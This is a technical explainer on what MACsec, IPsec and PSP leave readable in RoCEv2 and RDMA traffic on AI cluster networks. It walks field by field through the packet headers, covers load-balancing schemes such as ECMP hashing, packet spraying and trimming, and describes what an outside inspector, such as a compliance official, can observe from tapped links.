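# What MACsec, IPsec and PSP leave readable on AI cluster networks

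## What does a packet on an AI training network contain?

An AI cluster is a group of servers whose accelerators, usually GPUs, work together on one model. The accelerators exchange data over a fabric, which consists of the switches, cables and network cards that connect them. The cluster's operator can encrypt this traffic at several levels. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, normally on each link separately. IPsec encrypts at the level of IP packets. PSP, a protocol from Google, encrypts each connection with its own key and carries the result in UDP. An inspector is anyone who observes the traffic without holding its keys, such as a thief or an official checking compliance with an AI agreement. A field is readable if an inspector can see its value. All three methods leave part of every packet readable, because the equipment that delivers a packet needs some of its header fields. How much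 each method hides depends on what the packet contained before encryption.

### What accelerators send each other

A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so operators split it across many, and the parts must constantly exchange intermediate results. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026), a study of accelerator interconnects, describes the exchanges needed to run a trained model. Devices that split the computation of a single layer combine their partial results through collective operations such as all-reduce, in which every device contributes an array of numbers and receives the combined array. Devices that hold successive layers pass activations, the intermediate values between a model's input and its output, from one to the next. Serving systems also move the key-value cache, which holds attention data for text the model has already processed, often from the machines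 that process prompts to those that generate answers.

Training adds gradients, which the optimizer uses to update each weight. In data-parallel training, every worker computes gradients on its own share of the data, and an all-reduce combines them before the weights change. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) contrasts this gradient exchange, which produces large transfers that mainly need bandwidth, with inference split within layers, which produces small, frequent messages that must arrive before the next token can be generated. The contrast is weaker in large training runs, which split the model in several ways at once and so also communicate during the forward and backward passes.

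Some of this traffic never reaches an Ethernet cable, because accelerators inside one server or one tightly coupled rack often communicate over dedicated chip-to-chip links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. An inspector on the Ethernet fabric sees only the traffic between those servers or racks.

### RDMA, queue pairs and RoCEv2

Between servers, most of this data moves by RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its processor. A variant called GPUDirect RDMA lets the card access GPU memory directly, which avoids intermediate copies through the host's main memory (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). Software on the processors still allocates buffers, posts operations and handles their completion (*Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale*, 2026).

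In simplified form, a transfer begins when each application registers a region of memory with its network card, which issues a key for that region. The two sides then swap addresses, keys and connection numbers, commonly over an ordinary TCP connection. Next, the sender posts a request to write a buffer to a remote address. The sender's card fetches the data, cuts it into packets and sends them, and the remote card places the data in memory without the remote processor executing a matching operation.

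RDMA is fast because it bypasses the operating system. Inavolu and Hasan (2026) point out in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* that TLS and the Linux kernel's IPsec code therefore never process RDMA traffic, so in their example a key-value cache crosses the fabric unencrypted. RDMA has no built-in encryption either, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes. Anyone who wants to protect the traffic has to do so in the network card or beyond it, or encrypt the data before the card fetches it.

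The endpoint of an RDMA connection is a queue pair (QP), which consists of a send queue and a receive queue. The network card identifies each queue pair by a 24-bit number. In the reliable connection mode, which *RDMACell* (2026) describes as dominant for bulk data, each queue pair is connected to exactly one other, and the cards handle ordering and retransmission. NVIDIA's communication library NCCL opens two logical channels per remote GPU and per network card by default, according to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), and each channel has its own queue pairs, so counting queue pairs does not give the number of GPUs.

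RDMA's packet formats come from InfiniBand, a separate kind of network with its own cables and switches. RoCEv2 (RDMA over Converged Ethernet, version 2) puts InfiniBand's transport headers inside UDP, IP and Ethernet so that ordinary routers can forward the packets. Most RDMA deployments now use RoCEv2, as *RDMACell* reports. Its packets can be recognized by their UDP destination port, 4791, according to NVIDIA's *RDMA over Converged Ethernet*. A card with RoCE enabled treats everything that arrives for that port as RDMA.

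### Native InfiniBand

On a native InfiniBand network, a packet has no Ethernet or IP header. It begins with an 8-byte local route header containing a source and a destination local identifier (LID). According to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guidelines, a central program called the subnet manager assigns these identifiers and sets up the tables that switches use to forward packets. A packet that crosses from one subnet to another also carries a 40-byte global route header. This header has the layout of an IPv6 header but is not one, since InfiniBand defines no mapping between its global identifiers and IPv6 addresses, according to ManKier's *packet.transport.ib*, the manual page of a packet decoder. The next header is the same base transport header that RoCEv2 uses. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) counts 20 bytes of headers for a locally routed InfiniBand packet and 66 bytes of overhead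 for RoCEv2.

MACsec works on Ethernet frames, and IPsec and PSP work on IP packets, so none of them applies to native InfiniBand traffic. An operator can run IP traffic on top of InfiniBand and encrypt it with IPsec, but RDMA transfers do not travel that way. InfiniBand does have several kinds of "keys", but these are access tokens that the hardware compares with stored values, and NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* states that they "don't encrypt data". The current standard does not appear to have changed this. The InfiniBand Trade Association's *What's New in IBTA Specification Release 2.0* (2025) lists a key-management scheme for network probes among the additions, but no payload encryption. Unless the endpoints encrypt their data first, anyone who taps a native InfiniBand cable can read all of it.

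### The reference packet, field by field

Suppose a GPU in server A sends 1 MiB of gradients to a GPU in server B over unencrypted RoCEv2. A's network card transmits the data as a single RDMA WRITE message of 256 packets, each carrying 4,096 bytes of data. The first packet is laid out as follows, with bytes numbered from zero.

| Part | Size (bytes) | Position | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | 0–13 | Destination and source MAC address, type |
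| IPv4 header | 20 | 14–33 | Source and destination IP address, protocol, length, traffic class |
| UDP header | 8 | 34–41 | Source and destination port, length |
| Base transport header (BTH) | 12 | 42–53 | Operation code, partition key, destination queue pair, sequence number |
| RDMA extended header (RETH) | 16 | 54–69 | Remote memory address, memory key, total message length |
| Data | 4,096 | 70–4165 | Gradients |
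| Invariant CRC | 4 | 4166–4169 | Checksum of the parts that stay constant along the way |
| Frame check sequence | 4 | 4170–4173 | Checksum of the Ethernet frame |
| **Total** | **4,174** | | |

A VLAN tag, which some networks insert to separate traffic, would add 4 bytes, and IPv6 in place of IPv4 would add 20.

**MAC addresses** identify the two ends of the current hop. In a fabric whose switches route by IP address, each switch rewrites them, so on a cable in the middle of the fabric they identify two switch ports rather than servers A and B. The first three bytes of each address usually identify the equipment's manufacturer.

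**IP addresses** identify the sending and receiving network interfaces and, unlike MAC addresses, normally stay the same along the whole path. An inspector who has the operator's address plan can use them to tell which two servers a transfer is between and, over many packets, to map which servers work together and how much data they exchange. The IP header also contains the packet's length (4,156 bytes here) and a traffic class, which can distinguish bulk data from control messages if the operator marks them differently.

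**Ports.** Destination port 4791 marks the packet as RoCEv2. The sender can vary the source port so that switches spread the load over several paths. Unlike in most internet traffic, the source port does not identify an application. The two ports, the IP addresses and the protocol number form the five-tuple, which is usually used to identify a flow.

The receiving network card uses the 12-byte BTH to process each packet. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) describes a design for a programmable card that extracts the operation code, queue pair number and sequence number from each arriving packet, compares them with the stored state of the connection, and drops the packet if the sequence number is not acceptable. The exact field widths are in a header file that Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and System Fabric Works wrote for the software version of RoCE in Linux.

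**Operation code (8 bits).** The top three bits give the transport mode, with 000 for a reliable connection. The other five give the operation. O'Reilly's *RC Message Transfer Primer* lists 00110 for the first packet of an RDMA WRITE, 00111 for a middle packet, 01000 for the last, and 01010 for a write that fits in one packet. The reference packet has 00000110. An inspector can tell from this byte that server A is writing into server B's memory over a reliable connection, that this packet starts a new message, and that more packets will follow.

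**Partition key (16 bits).** On native InfiniBand, this field separates groups of machines much as a VLAN does. Fifteen bits identify the partition and one bit indicates the membership type. RoCE has no subnet manager to assign partitions, and the Linux header file defines a default of 0xFFFF. If an operator keeps the default everywhere, the field carries no information.

**Destination queue pair (24 bits).** This number is arbitrary but stays the same for the life of a connection, so an inspector can use it to distinguish the many connections between one pair of servers, even when they share a five-tuple.

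**Packet sequence number (24 bits).** The sender raises this number by one with each packet so that the receiver can detect losses and duplicates. It also lets an inspector estimate traffic volume from a sample of packets. If two sampled packets of a bulk write carry the numbers 1,000 and 9,000 for the same queue pair, about 8,000 packets were sent between them, or about 33 MB of data at 4,096 bytes per packet. The counter wraps after 16.8 million packets, so the total is ambiguous if more than that could have been sent between samples. At the same packet size, that is 64 GiB, which a single connection filling a 400-gigabit link would send in about 1.4 seconds.

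The BTH has no field for the source queue pair. In a reliable connection the receiver doesn't need one, because its card stored the peer's identity when the two sides set up the connection. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Export of RoCEv2 BTH Using IPFIX*, a draft standard for reporting BTH fields to monitoring systems, therefore define a source queue pair element with the qualification "if present". RDMA's datagram mode does include the number, in an extra 8-byte header. An inspector of the reference packet has to infer it from the setup messages, if those are readable, or from B's acknowledgements, which carry A's queue pair as their destination. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) proposes a transport for training built on datagram mode, so each packet would carry its source queue pair, along with a message number and the position of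 its data within the message.

The 16-byte extended header (RETH) comes next, but only in the first packet of an RDMA request.

**Remote memory address (64 bits).** This is the virtual address in B's memory where the data will go. An outsider can learn little from a single address, but training software tends to reuse its buffers, so the same address may recur once per training step. An inspector could use the recurrences to time the steps.

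**Memory key (32 bits).** B's card issued this key when the application registered the buffer, and it rejects any write that doesn't carry the correct key. Because the key is sent unencrypted, it protects against mistakes better than against attackers. An attacker who can read the link and inject packets could get the key, the address, the queue pair and the current sequence number from a single packet, and these are most of what a forged write requires.

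The **total message length** field (32 bits) contains 1,048,576, the length in bytes of the whole message, so an inspector can learn the size of the transfer from this packet alone. Message sizes reflect how the software divides up the model, so this is perhaps the most informative number in the headers for anyone trying to work out what a cluster is doing. The 255 packets that follow have no extended header and are 16 bytes shorter, at 4,158 bytes. An inspector who starts watching in the middle of a message has to count packets or wait for the next message.

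**Data.** If the gradients are in a 16-bit format, the packet holds 2,048 of them. No header field gives the number format, or the layer or weight each gradient belongs to, but an inspector who knows the software and records enough packets might be able to work these out.

**Checksums.** The invariant CRC covers the parts of the packet that should not change between sender and receiver. The frame check sequence covers the whole Ethernet frame, and each switch that changes a header computes a new one. Both catch accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because they involve no secret and anyone who alters the packet can compute a matching checksum.

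### Authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption is the usual way to hide data and make tampering detectable, and it does both in a single operation. Network hardware commonly uses the cipher AES-GCM for this. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* names it for MACsec and IPsec, and NVIDIA's datasheet for the ConnectX-9 network card lists AES-GCM acceleration for IPsec, TLS and PSP.

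The sender starts from a secret key K that it shares with the receiver and a number N that it must never use twice with the same key. It also divides the bytes it wants to protect into a part P to hide and a part A to leave in the open. The operation then yields two results:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, P, A)

C is the ciphertext, which is exactly as long as P. T is the integrity check value (ICV), a tag, normally 16 bytes long, that depends on both C and A. Because C and P are the same length, this kind of encryption does not hide a packet's size unless the sender adds padding.

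A method could encrypt the extended header and the data of the reference packet, authenticate the BTH without encrypting it, and do neither for the Ethernet, IP and UDP headers. An inspector would then be unable to read the memory address, the memory key, the message length or the gradients. The queue pair and sequence number would still be readable, but nobody could change them unnoticed, because B's card would find that the ICV no longer matched and would discard the packet. The outer headers would be both readable and changeable, which an attacker could exploit but routers need, because they have to lower the IP header's hop counter at every step.

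Only someone with the key can check the ICV. B's card repeats the calculation, and a match shows that a holder of the key produced exactly these bytes. To an inspector without the key, the ICV is 16 bytes that look random. Handing over the key later would let the inspector decrypt a recorded packet and confirm that it matches its ICV, but this would not establish which end sent it. Both ends hold the same key, so either could have made the ICV, and by then so could the inspector. A valid ICV also doesn't show what the data means, since an operator could encrypt random filler and still get a valid ICV.

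### Where an inspector can stand

A network tap on a cable copies the traffic without disturbing it. On optical fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter, which diverts a share of the light and has no electronics that inspectors would need to trust. The tap delivers frames as they are on that link, including any encryption applied by the two ends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a rate of 100 gigabytes per second for a single tap, which would fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The paper concludes that inspectors would need to sample heavily or process the traffic as it passes.

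Most data-centre switches can copy selected traffic to a spare port, called a **mirror port**. The switch makes the copy after removing any encryption that ends there, so the copy can contain more readable fields than the traffic on the cable. However, the inspector depends on how the operator configures the switch, and the mirror port may drop packets when the switch is busy. A switch can also export a summary instead of the packets. For these summaries, Lin and Zhang's draft covers the operation code, partition key, queue pair and sequence number. Lin and Zhang warn that parsing these fields may slow the exporting device, suggest sampling as one remedy, and treat queue pair numbers as sensitive details of the network's topology.

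**At the site's edge.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. These wires are far fewer than the links inside, but a training run's gradients cross them only if the operator splits the job across sites. Even then, the reference packet might be inside another packet. NVIDIA sells appliances that join two InfiniBand sites over Ethernet. According to its *General MetroX Deployment Guidelines*, they wrap each InfiniBand packet and send it through a RoCE session between the two appliances. The *MetroX-3 XC TQ8400 User Manual* adds that some models encrypt what they transmit. If the appliances encrypt, an inspector on the long-distance line can read their IP addresses but not the identifiers of the machines behind them.

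## Which header fields do the switches need to read?

Switches need a packet's destination address to deliver it. In an AI cluster they usually need other fields too, because many equally short routes connect any two servers and the switches have to divide the traffic among them. They may also sort packets by priority, mark them when queues build up, or shorten them when buffers are full. An Ethernet switch may use the following fields of the reference packet.

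| Field | What the switch does with it | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Destination IP address | Looks up the possible next hops | Always |
| Hop counter | Lowers it by one | On every routed hop |
| Rest of the five-tuple | Picks one of several equal paths | When switches balance load by hashing |
| Destination queue pair | Adds it to the hash | Only if the operator turns this on |
| DSCP (6 bits of the traffic class) | Chooses a queue | When traffic has several priorities |
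| ECN (the other 2 bits) | Writes a congestion mark | When the endpoints react to such marks |
| IP length | Corrects it after trimming the packet | Only if the operator turns trimming on |

Switches don't need to read the memory address, memory key, message length or gradients to deliver a packet, except in fabrics where the switches add up gradients themselves to speed up collective operations. An operator can therefore hide everything after the UDP header and the network will still work, though perhaps more slowly.

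### Hashing the five-tuple

In a typical fabric each server connects to a leaf switch, and each leaf connects to many spine switches, any of which can reach the destination's leaf. The standard way to choose among them is equal-cost multipath routing (ECMP). As Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, the switch looks up a set of output ports for the destination and then uses a hash function to pick one. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. In the notation of *ARK* (2026), a paper on routing collisions, the choice among K equal paths is essentially

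path = H(source IP, destination IP, source port, destination port, protocol) mod K

All packets with the same five-tuple take the same path, so they normally arrive in order. Ordinary RoCEv2 depends on this because its network cards commonly treat a gap in the sequence numbers as a loss, and the sender then retransmits everything from the missing packet onwards.

The hash does not depend on how much data a flow carries, so two large flows can land on the same link and get half its bandwidth each while neighbouring links are idle. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that two random flows have a 25% chance of colliding with four equal paths and a 6.25% chance with sixteen. The chance rises quickly as flows are added. If a server's eight network cards each send one flow across sixteen paths, the chance that at least two flows share a path is about 88%.

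Training traffic has few flows, and each can fill a link, so the load doesn't even out across links as thousands of small flows mostly would. In *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale*, Gangidi, Miao and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 flows on 16 links and found that the busiest link had, on average, over 1.2 times the mean number of flows. The imbalance was much worse in production, because a GPU doing all-reduce in a 128-GPU job had only about four queue pairs on average. A training step has to wait for its slowest transfer, so one bad collision between flows on the same link can hold up many GPUs.

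Switches could instead move a flow to a quieter path whenever the sender pauses. *RDMACell* argues that this is unlikely to help, because RDMA cards send so smoothly that there are no pauses. Gangidi and colleagues got better results in early tests, with pauses of 256 to 512 microseconds. Part of the benefit came from choosing each flow's initial path by current load rather than by hash, which works even if the flow never pauses.

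### How RoCEv2 fills the source port

All RoCEv2 connections between two given network cards have the same five-tuple apart from the UDP source port, so that port is RoCEv2's entropy field.

Linux has a shared function for choosing it. Zhang (2020), in *RDMA/core*, a change to the kernel's RDMA code, derives the port from the queue pair numbers at the two ends, a and b:

1. Multiply them: v = a × b. Each number has up to 24 bits, so the product has up to 48.
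2. Fold the high bits into the low ones. Replace v with v XOR (v shifted right by 20 bits), then replace the result with itself XOR (itself shifted right by 40 bits). Keep the lowest 20 bits and call them F.
3. Split F into its top 6 bits and its bottom 14 bits, and XOR the two parts.
4. Add 49,152, which puts the result in the range 49,152 to 65,535.

(XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.)

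For example, queue pairs 300 and 500 have the product 150,000, which fits in 20 bits, so step 2 leaves it unchanged. Since 150,000 = 9 × 16,384 + 2,544, the top part is 9 and the bottom part is 2,544. Their XOR is 2,553, and adding 49,152 gives port 51705. Queue pairs 250 and 600 also have the product 150,000, so they get the same port.

The calculation uses only the product, which the folding then reduces to one of 16,384 ports, so an inspector who reads 51705 can't work back to 300 and 500. The port still separates most connections. If the results are spread evenly, two connections between the same pair of cards have a 1 in 16,384 chance of sharing a port.

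The port does leak a little about the queue pair numbers, though. If an inspector already knows one of them, the port narrows the other from 16.8 million possibilities to roughly a thousand, or fewer if the card assigns numbers from a narrow range. Both ends also calculate the same port, as Zhang intended, because multiplication gives the same answer in either order. Server A's gradients and server B's acknowledgements both have source port 51705, for example. An inspector can therefore match the two directions of a connection even if encryption hides both queue pair numbers, provided the encrypted packet still shows the original port.

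Software can override the calculation by setting a flow label, a 20-bit value from which the kernel derives the port instead. In *RDMA/core* (Zhu, 2022), the kernel uses the queue pair numbers only when that label is zero. Not every driver used the shared function from the start. *RDMA/mlx5* (Zhang, 2020) added it to the driver for Mellanox cards, and Zhu (2022) proposed it for three more, including Intel's, where the stated aim was to "Make the source udp port vary". *ScaleAcross* (2026), a design for training across several data centres, suggests that related queue pair numbers can skew the choice of path even when ports vary, and proposes assigning different queue pairs to separate parts of the port range.

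### Meta's queue pair hashing

Meta ran into the limits of the source port in production. Gangidi and colleagues first tried plain ECMP, then a scheme that fixed each packet's path according to its destination. The fixed paths worked only when a job filled whole racks and no links failed. When jobs only partly filled racks, training slowed, sometimes by more than 30%. As a stopgap, Meta doubled the capacity of the links from each rack into the fabric.

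Meta then returned to ECMP and spread the messages between two cards over several queue pairs, to give the hash more flows. This helped less than expected. In some cases different queue pairs had the same UDP source port, so the switches still treated them as one flow. Meta therefore configured the switches to read the destination queue pair as well and include it in the hash. In the reference packet that field is at bytes 47 to 49, inside the BTH, which switches normally ignore.

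The two changes together improved all-reduce performance by up to 40% over plain ECMP with no extra queue pairs. Gangidi and colleagues don't give a figure for the hashing change alone. Even with both changes, the load on individual links ranged from 40% to 90% of capacity. A central controller that assigned paths to flows kept the links at a uniform 80% and did 5–10% better on collective operations. Meta considered it too complex for its largest networks, however. The controller also used readable fields, identifying flows by their source port and destination address range.

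Meta has since moved away from hashing whole flows. Meta (2025) describes a fabric whose edge switches cut packets into cells, send the cells over all available paths, and reassemble the packets at the far edge. Meta has built clusters of thousands of GPUs this way. A tap on a cable inside such a fabric would capture cells rather than whole Ethernet frames, and an inspector would have to reassemble them. The top layer, which joins these fabrics, still uses ordinary routing. Meta reports that uneven hashing reappears there but matters less because little traffic crosses that layer. Meta (2026) presents MetaRoCE, a transport in which the network card itself spreads each connection over many paths. It needs only ECMP and congestion marks from the switches, so they don't have to read the queue pair.

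Juniper's *Queue-Pair Hashing for RDMA Flows* still documents queue pair hashing as a switch feature for AI training networks, to handle RoCEv2 traffic whose ports may not vary enough. Meta adopted it for the same reason.

### When encryption hides the hashed fields

If an operator relies on queue pair hashing and then encrypts the BTH from server to server, the result depends on how the switches recognise RoCEv2. If they look for destination port 4791 and the encrypted packets no longer have it, they will probably fall back to the ordinary five-tuple. If they keep reading the same byte positions, those bytes may now hold ciphertext or a packet counter, which changes with every packet. The switches would then spread a single connection over many paths, and ordinary RoCEv2 cards would treat the reordering as packet loss.

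Falling back to the five-tuple may do little harm, because a source port derived from the queue pairs already separates most of the flows that the queue pair field would separate. The harm comes mainly when different flows get the same source port. Meta's 40% figure therefore probably overstates the harm, especially as it includes the benefit of the extra queue pairs.

Hiding the UDP ports as well is more serious, because a switch that can use only the IP addresses and the protocol number treats all connections between two network cards as one flow. An operator who spreads traffic over sixteen queue pairs would then get one path instead of up to sixteen. In *Considerations around Transport Header Confidentiality, Network Operations, and the Evolution of Internet Transport Protocols* (RFC 9065), Fairhurst and Perkins (2021) point out that switches may be unable to separate flows once a transport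 combines them into an encrypted aggregate. With IPv6, the sender can use the flow label in the IP header to keep them apart. PSP varies the source port in the unencrypted outer UDP header for the same purpose.

Either way, the sender gives every packet in a flow the same readable value. An inspector can use that value to tell flows apart, as the switch does, and then count and measure them without learning the queue pair numbers behind it. As long as the network uses hashing to keep each flow on one path, the operator has to accept this exposure or lose some load balancing.

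### Packet spraying

Packet spraying removes that constraint by sending the packets of one connection over many paths. The sender changes the entropy field from packet to packet, so ordinary ECMP switches hash the packets onto different links. The receiving card has to accept packets in any order. Ordinary RoCEv2 is badly suited to this because only the first packet of an RDMA WRITE contains the memory address.

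Spraying helps most when there are few connections. *OpenRDMA* (2026) compares it with a fixed path per queue pair, using four links of equal delay. With one queue pair and 16 KiB messages, spraying raised throughput from 92.2 to 323.5 gigabits per second. With 4 KiB messages, however, spraying was slower than fixed paths, at 164.2 gigabits per second against 211.8. Each message happened to split into one nearly full packet and one of 28 bytes, so sending packets over the links in turn did not spread the bytes evenly.

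OpenAI and Microsoft spray packets in their largest training clusters. Their transport, MRC, typically gives each queue pair 128 to 256 entropy values and uses a different one for each packet, according to Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) lists this rotation as mandatory. MetaRoCE uses one source port per path, and the network card can change a path's port at any time to move traffic off a bad route.

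An inspector can then no longer match each source port to a connection. If a queue pair rotates evenly through 128 source ports, each port accounts for less than 1% of its packets, and an inspector who counts five-tuples could overestimate the number of connections a hundredfold. A tap on one cable between switches also catches only a fraction of each connection's packets. The inspector can regroup the packets by destination queue pair if that field is readable. If encryption hides it, the inspector can still add up the traffic between two IP addresses but may not be able to divide the total among connections. Because spraying is designed for speed rather than secrecy, it may leave patterns. If a sender keeps reusing the same set of source ports, an inspector could work out over time which ones belong together.

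Many networks will carry both sprayed packets and single-path flows for some time. *Congestion Control for Spraying with Congested Paths* (2025) considers RoCEv2 networks where the two share links. The large single-path flows make some links much busier than others, which may cause the senders of sprayed packets to slow down too much. An inspector on such a network can't assume that a source port means the same thing for every packet.

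### Traffic class and congestion marks

The IP header's traffic class byte has two parts. The upper six bits are the differentiated services code point (DSCP), which a switch uses to choose a queue for the packet. The lower two are for explicit congestion notification (ECN).

Meta's switches used DSCP to apply priority flow control, in which a switch whose buffer is filling up signals its neighbour to pause one class of traffic. They also gave a faster queue to the small "clear to send" packets that a receiver sends to allow the next transfer. Ultra Ethernet separates bulk data from acknowledgements and other control packets. Encrypting everything above the IP header leaves these markings readable. The operator could put all traffic in one class, but control packets would then wait behind bulk data.

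Switches both read and write the ECN field. A sender that supports ECN sets the field to one of two values meaning "capable", and a switch with a growing queue changes it to "congestion experienced". The receiver reports the mark to the sender, which slows down or, in MRC, temporarily avoids that path. Meta stopped using the marks to control sending rates on its RoCEv2 networks when it moved to 400-gigabit links, after finding the scheme hard to tune.

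Switches have to change the ECN field in transit, so the two servers cannot include it in an ICV that only they can compute. Hoefler and colleagues accept this in the design of TSS, Ultra Ethernet's encryption layer, which treats the switches as untrusted but leaves congestion marks unauthenticated. Someone who can alter packets on a cable could add false marks and slow a training job without the ICV check failing. A passive inspector can read the marks and learn where the fabric is congested.

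### Trimmed packets

A switch with a full buffer normally drops packets, and the sender may not detect the loss until a timer expires. With packet trimming, the switch cuts off most of the payload and forwards the rest, including the headers, usually at higher priority. The receiver uses the shortened packet to identify the missing data and requests it again.

A switch can trim packets without understanding their transport headers. Nokia's *Packet trimming* describes switches that use DSCP to decide which packets they may trim, then give the trimmed packets a different DSCP, correct the IP length and recalculate the Ethernet checksum. NVIDIA's *Packet Trimming* describes similar re-marking on its Spectrum-4 and later switches. In the IETF draft *TCP Trimming* (2026), which applies the idea to TCP, the switch likewise updates only IP fields and leaves the TCP header alone, to avoid having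 to parse it. EANTC's *Ultra Ethernet Consortium (UEC)* reports that when the test laboratory overloaded a switch port, 1,000-byte packets came out at 206 bytes, with their traffic class changed from 0 to 24.

Trimming causes more difficulty for the receiver, which needs the connection identifier and sequence number to request the right packet. The trimmed packet must be long enough to include these fields, and encryption pushes them further back by adding headers in front. The switch also cuts off the ICV, which is at the end of the packet, and the receiver could not check it anyway without the missing ciphertext. Whatever the receiver reads from a trimmed packet is therefore unauthenticated, whether or not it was encrypted. Ultra Ethernet limits the damage a forger could do, for example by forbidding a trimmed packet from opening a new connection.

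An inspector can recognise trimmed packets by their length and DSCP, and count them to see when and where buffers overflow. Trimming does not expose any field that encryption hid, because the switch shortens the packet without decrypting it.

### Hiding headers and running the network

In RFC 9065, Fairhurst and Perkins treat the choice of which header fields to leave readable as a trade-off. Internet network operators have long used transport headers to separate flows, measure losses and delays, and find faults. Others can use the same headers to profile users or to block and throttle their traffic. Fairhurst and Perkins do not prescribe a balance, and expect different parties to weigh the two sides differently. An operator who can no longer read the headers can send test traffic, have endpoints expose selected information, or draw less reliable conclusions from packet sizes and timing.

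The operator of an AI cluster loses less visibility by encrypting than an internet provider does, because it also controls the servers at both ends. Its network cards track every queue pair and can count every retransmission. In the MRC clusters, software on each server sends probes along known paths to find failed links, and Araujo and colleagues trust the resulting map more than the switches' own reports. Operators of such clusters therefore still need readable headers mostly for delivery and load balancing rather than for measurement.

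An outside inspector is more like the internet provider, with access to the cables but not the servers. Fairhurst and Perkins note that an observer can measure a flow's throughput without reading its transport headers if something else identifies the flow and the observer knows the size of the overhead. Measuring only the useful data is harder, because the observer needs sequence numbers to recognise retransmissions. On a fabric that loses many packets, an inspector who can't read the sequence numbers would count some gradients twice.

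## What does MACsec leave readable?

MACsec encrypts almost the whole Ethernet frame. On a protected cable, an inspector can read the two MAC addresses, a short tag that MACsec adds and the length of the frame, but not the IP addresses, ports or RDMA headers. But in most AI fabrics, the encryption ends at the far end of each cable, so every switch on the path handles the packets unencrypted.

### The protected frame

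The sender inserts a security tag after the MAC addresses and an ICV after the data. If a link uses MACsec with AES-GCM, the first packet of the reference transfer has this layout on the cable:

| Part | Size (bytes) | Position | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination MAC address | 6 | 0–5 | Yes |
| Source MAC address | 6 | 6–11 | Yes |
| MACsec EtherType (0x88E5) | 2 | 12–13 | Yes |
| Control bits and association number | 1 | 14 | Yes |
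| Short length | 1 | 15 | Yes |
| Packet number | 4 | 16–19 | Yes |
| Ciphertext: original type field, IP and UDP headers, BTH, RETH, gradients, invariant CRC | 4,158 | 20–4177 | No |
| ICV | 16 | 4178–4193 | Yes, but it looks random |
| Frame check sequence | 4 | 4194–4197 | Yes |
| **Total** | **4,198** | | |

AES-GCM authenticates the MAC addresses and the tag without encrypting them, and encrypts everything from the original type field to the invariant CRC.

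The *jmacsec Class Reference*, documentation for the Protocol++ networking library, reproduces the standard's definition of each field in the MACsec tag. The EtherType marks the frame as MACsec. It replaces the original type field, which would have identified an IP packet, so an inspector can see that the link uses MACsec but not which protocol is inside.

Two of the six control bits show whether the sender encrypted the data or only authenticated it. Authentication alone is meant for operators who want to detect tampering but keep the traffic visible. In that mode, inspectors and monitoring software can read the entire packet without holding a key that would also let them forge frames.

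The receiver uses the two-bit association number to identify which of up to four keys applies. When the two ends change keys, this number changes and the packet numbers normally restart, so an inspector can see when each change happened.

The short length field gives the ciphertext's length in bytes if it is under 48, and is zero otherwise. The receiver needs it because Ethernet pads very short frames, and the padding would make the ICV hard to find. Even a RoCEv2 acknowledgement over IPv4 has 50 bytes of ciphertext, so the field is zero for nearly all RDMA traffic.

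The packet number rises by one with every frame the sender transmits under one key, so an inspector can estimate traffic from samples of this number, as with the sequence number in the BTH. The estimate covers everything sent in one direction of the link rather than a single queue pair.

An optional 8-byte secure channel identifier, made up of a MAC address belonging to the encrypting device and a 16-bit port number, can follow the packet number. A link with only two ends does not need it in the frame, although both ends still use it in the encryption. An example frame in Seaman's *Suggestion for amendment to IEEE Std 802.1AE* (2025) includes the identifier. The frame's control byte, 0x2C, means that the identifier is present, the data is encrypted and the association number is 0. The MAC address in the identifier differs from the frame's source address, so anyone inspecting the frame would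 learn a second address.

### What an inspector loses on the cable

MACsec encrypts all the fields that switches use for routing and load balancing: the IP addresses, the ports, the traffic class with its congestion marks, and the destination queue pair. It also encrypts the operation code, the sequence number and the message length. An inspector with one tap can't read which servers are communicating, or even whether the traffic is RDMA.

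The inspector can still work out the exact original length of each frame, because MACsec adds the same 24 bytes to every frame on such a link. In the reference transfer, the first packet has a 16-byte extended header that the others lack, so the inspector would see one frame of 4,198 bytes followed by 255 frames of 4,182. If a link carries few connections at a time, the longer frames mark where messages begin, and the inspector can count the frames between them to estimate the message size.

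The two ends also exchange key agreement messages, which travel in unencrypted frames of their own type. According to Cisco's *Configuring MACsec Encryption*, a guide to its Catalyst switches, these are the only unencrypted traffic between two switches that use MACsec, and a switch sends them every two seconds by default. The messages carry new keys only in encrypted form, but some can also announce which ciphers a device supports, and an inspector can read those announcements.

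MACsec normally hides VLAN tags. According to Nokia, it encrypts the VLAN tag along with the rest and leaves only the two MAC addresses in clear text ahead of its security tag. But an operator may need to send protected frames through a switched network that sorts traffic by VLAN. *MACsec Enhanced* (Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) describes how some implementations therefore leave the VLAN tag in front of the security tag, neither encrypted nor authenticated, so that switches can read and change it. A network provider can also require a readable outer tag to select a service, and *802.1AE*, the IEEE 802.1 standards group's page on MACsec, lists a class of encryption devices designed for such networks.

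A readable VLAN tag gives the inspector a 12-bit network number and a 3-bit priority. The network number may distinguish one tenant or job from another if the operator assigns VLANs that way. The priority may distinguish bulk data from control messages, much as DSCP does in the hidden IP header.

### Hop by hop through a routed fabric

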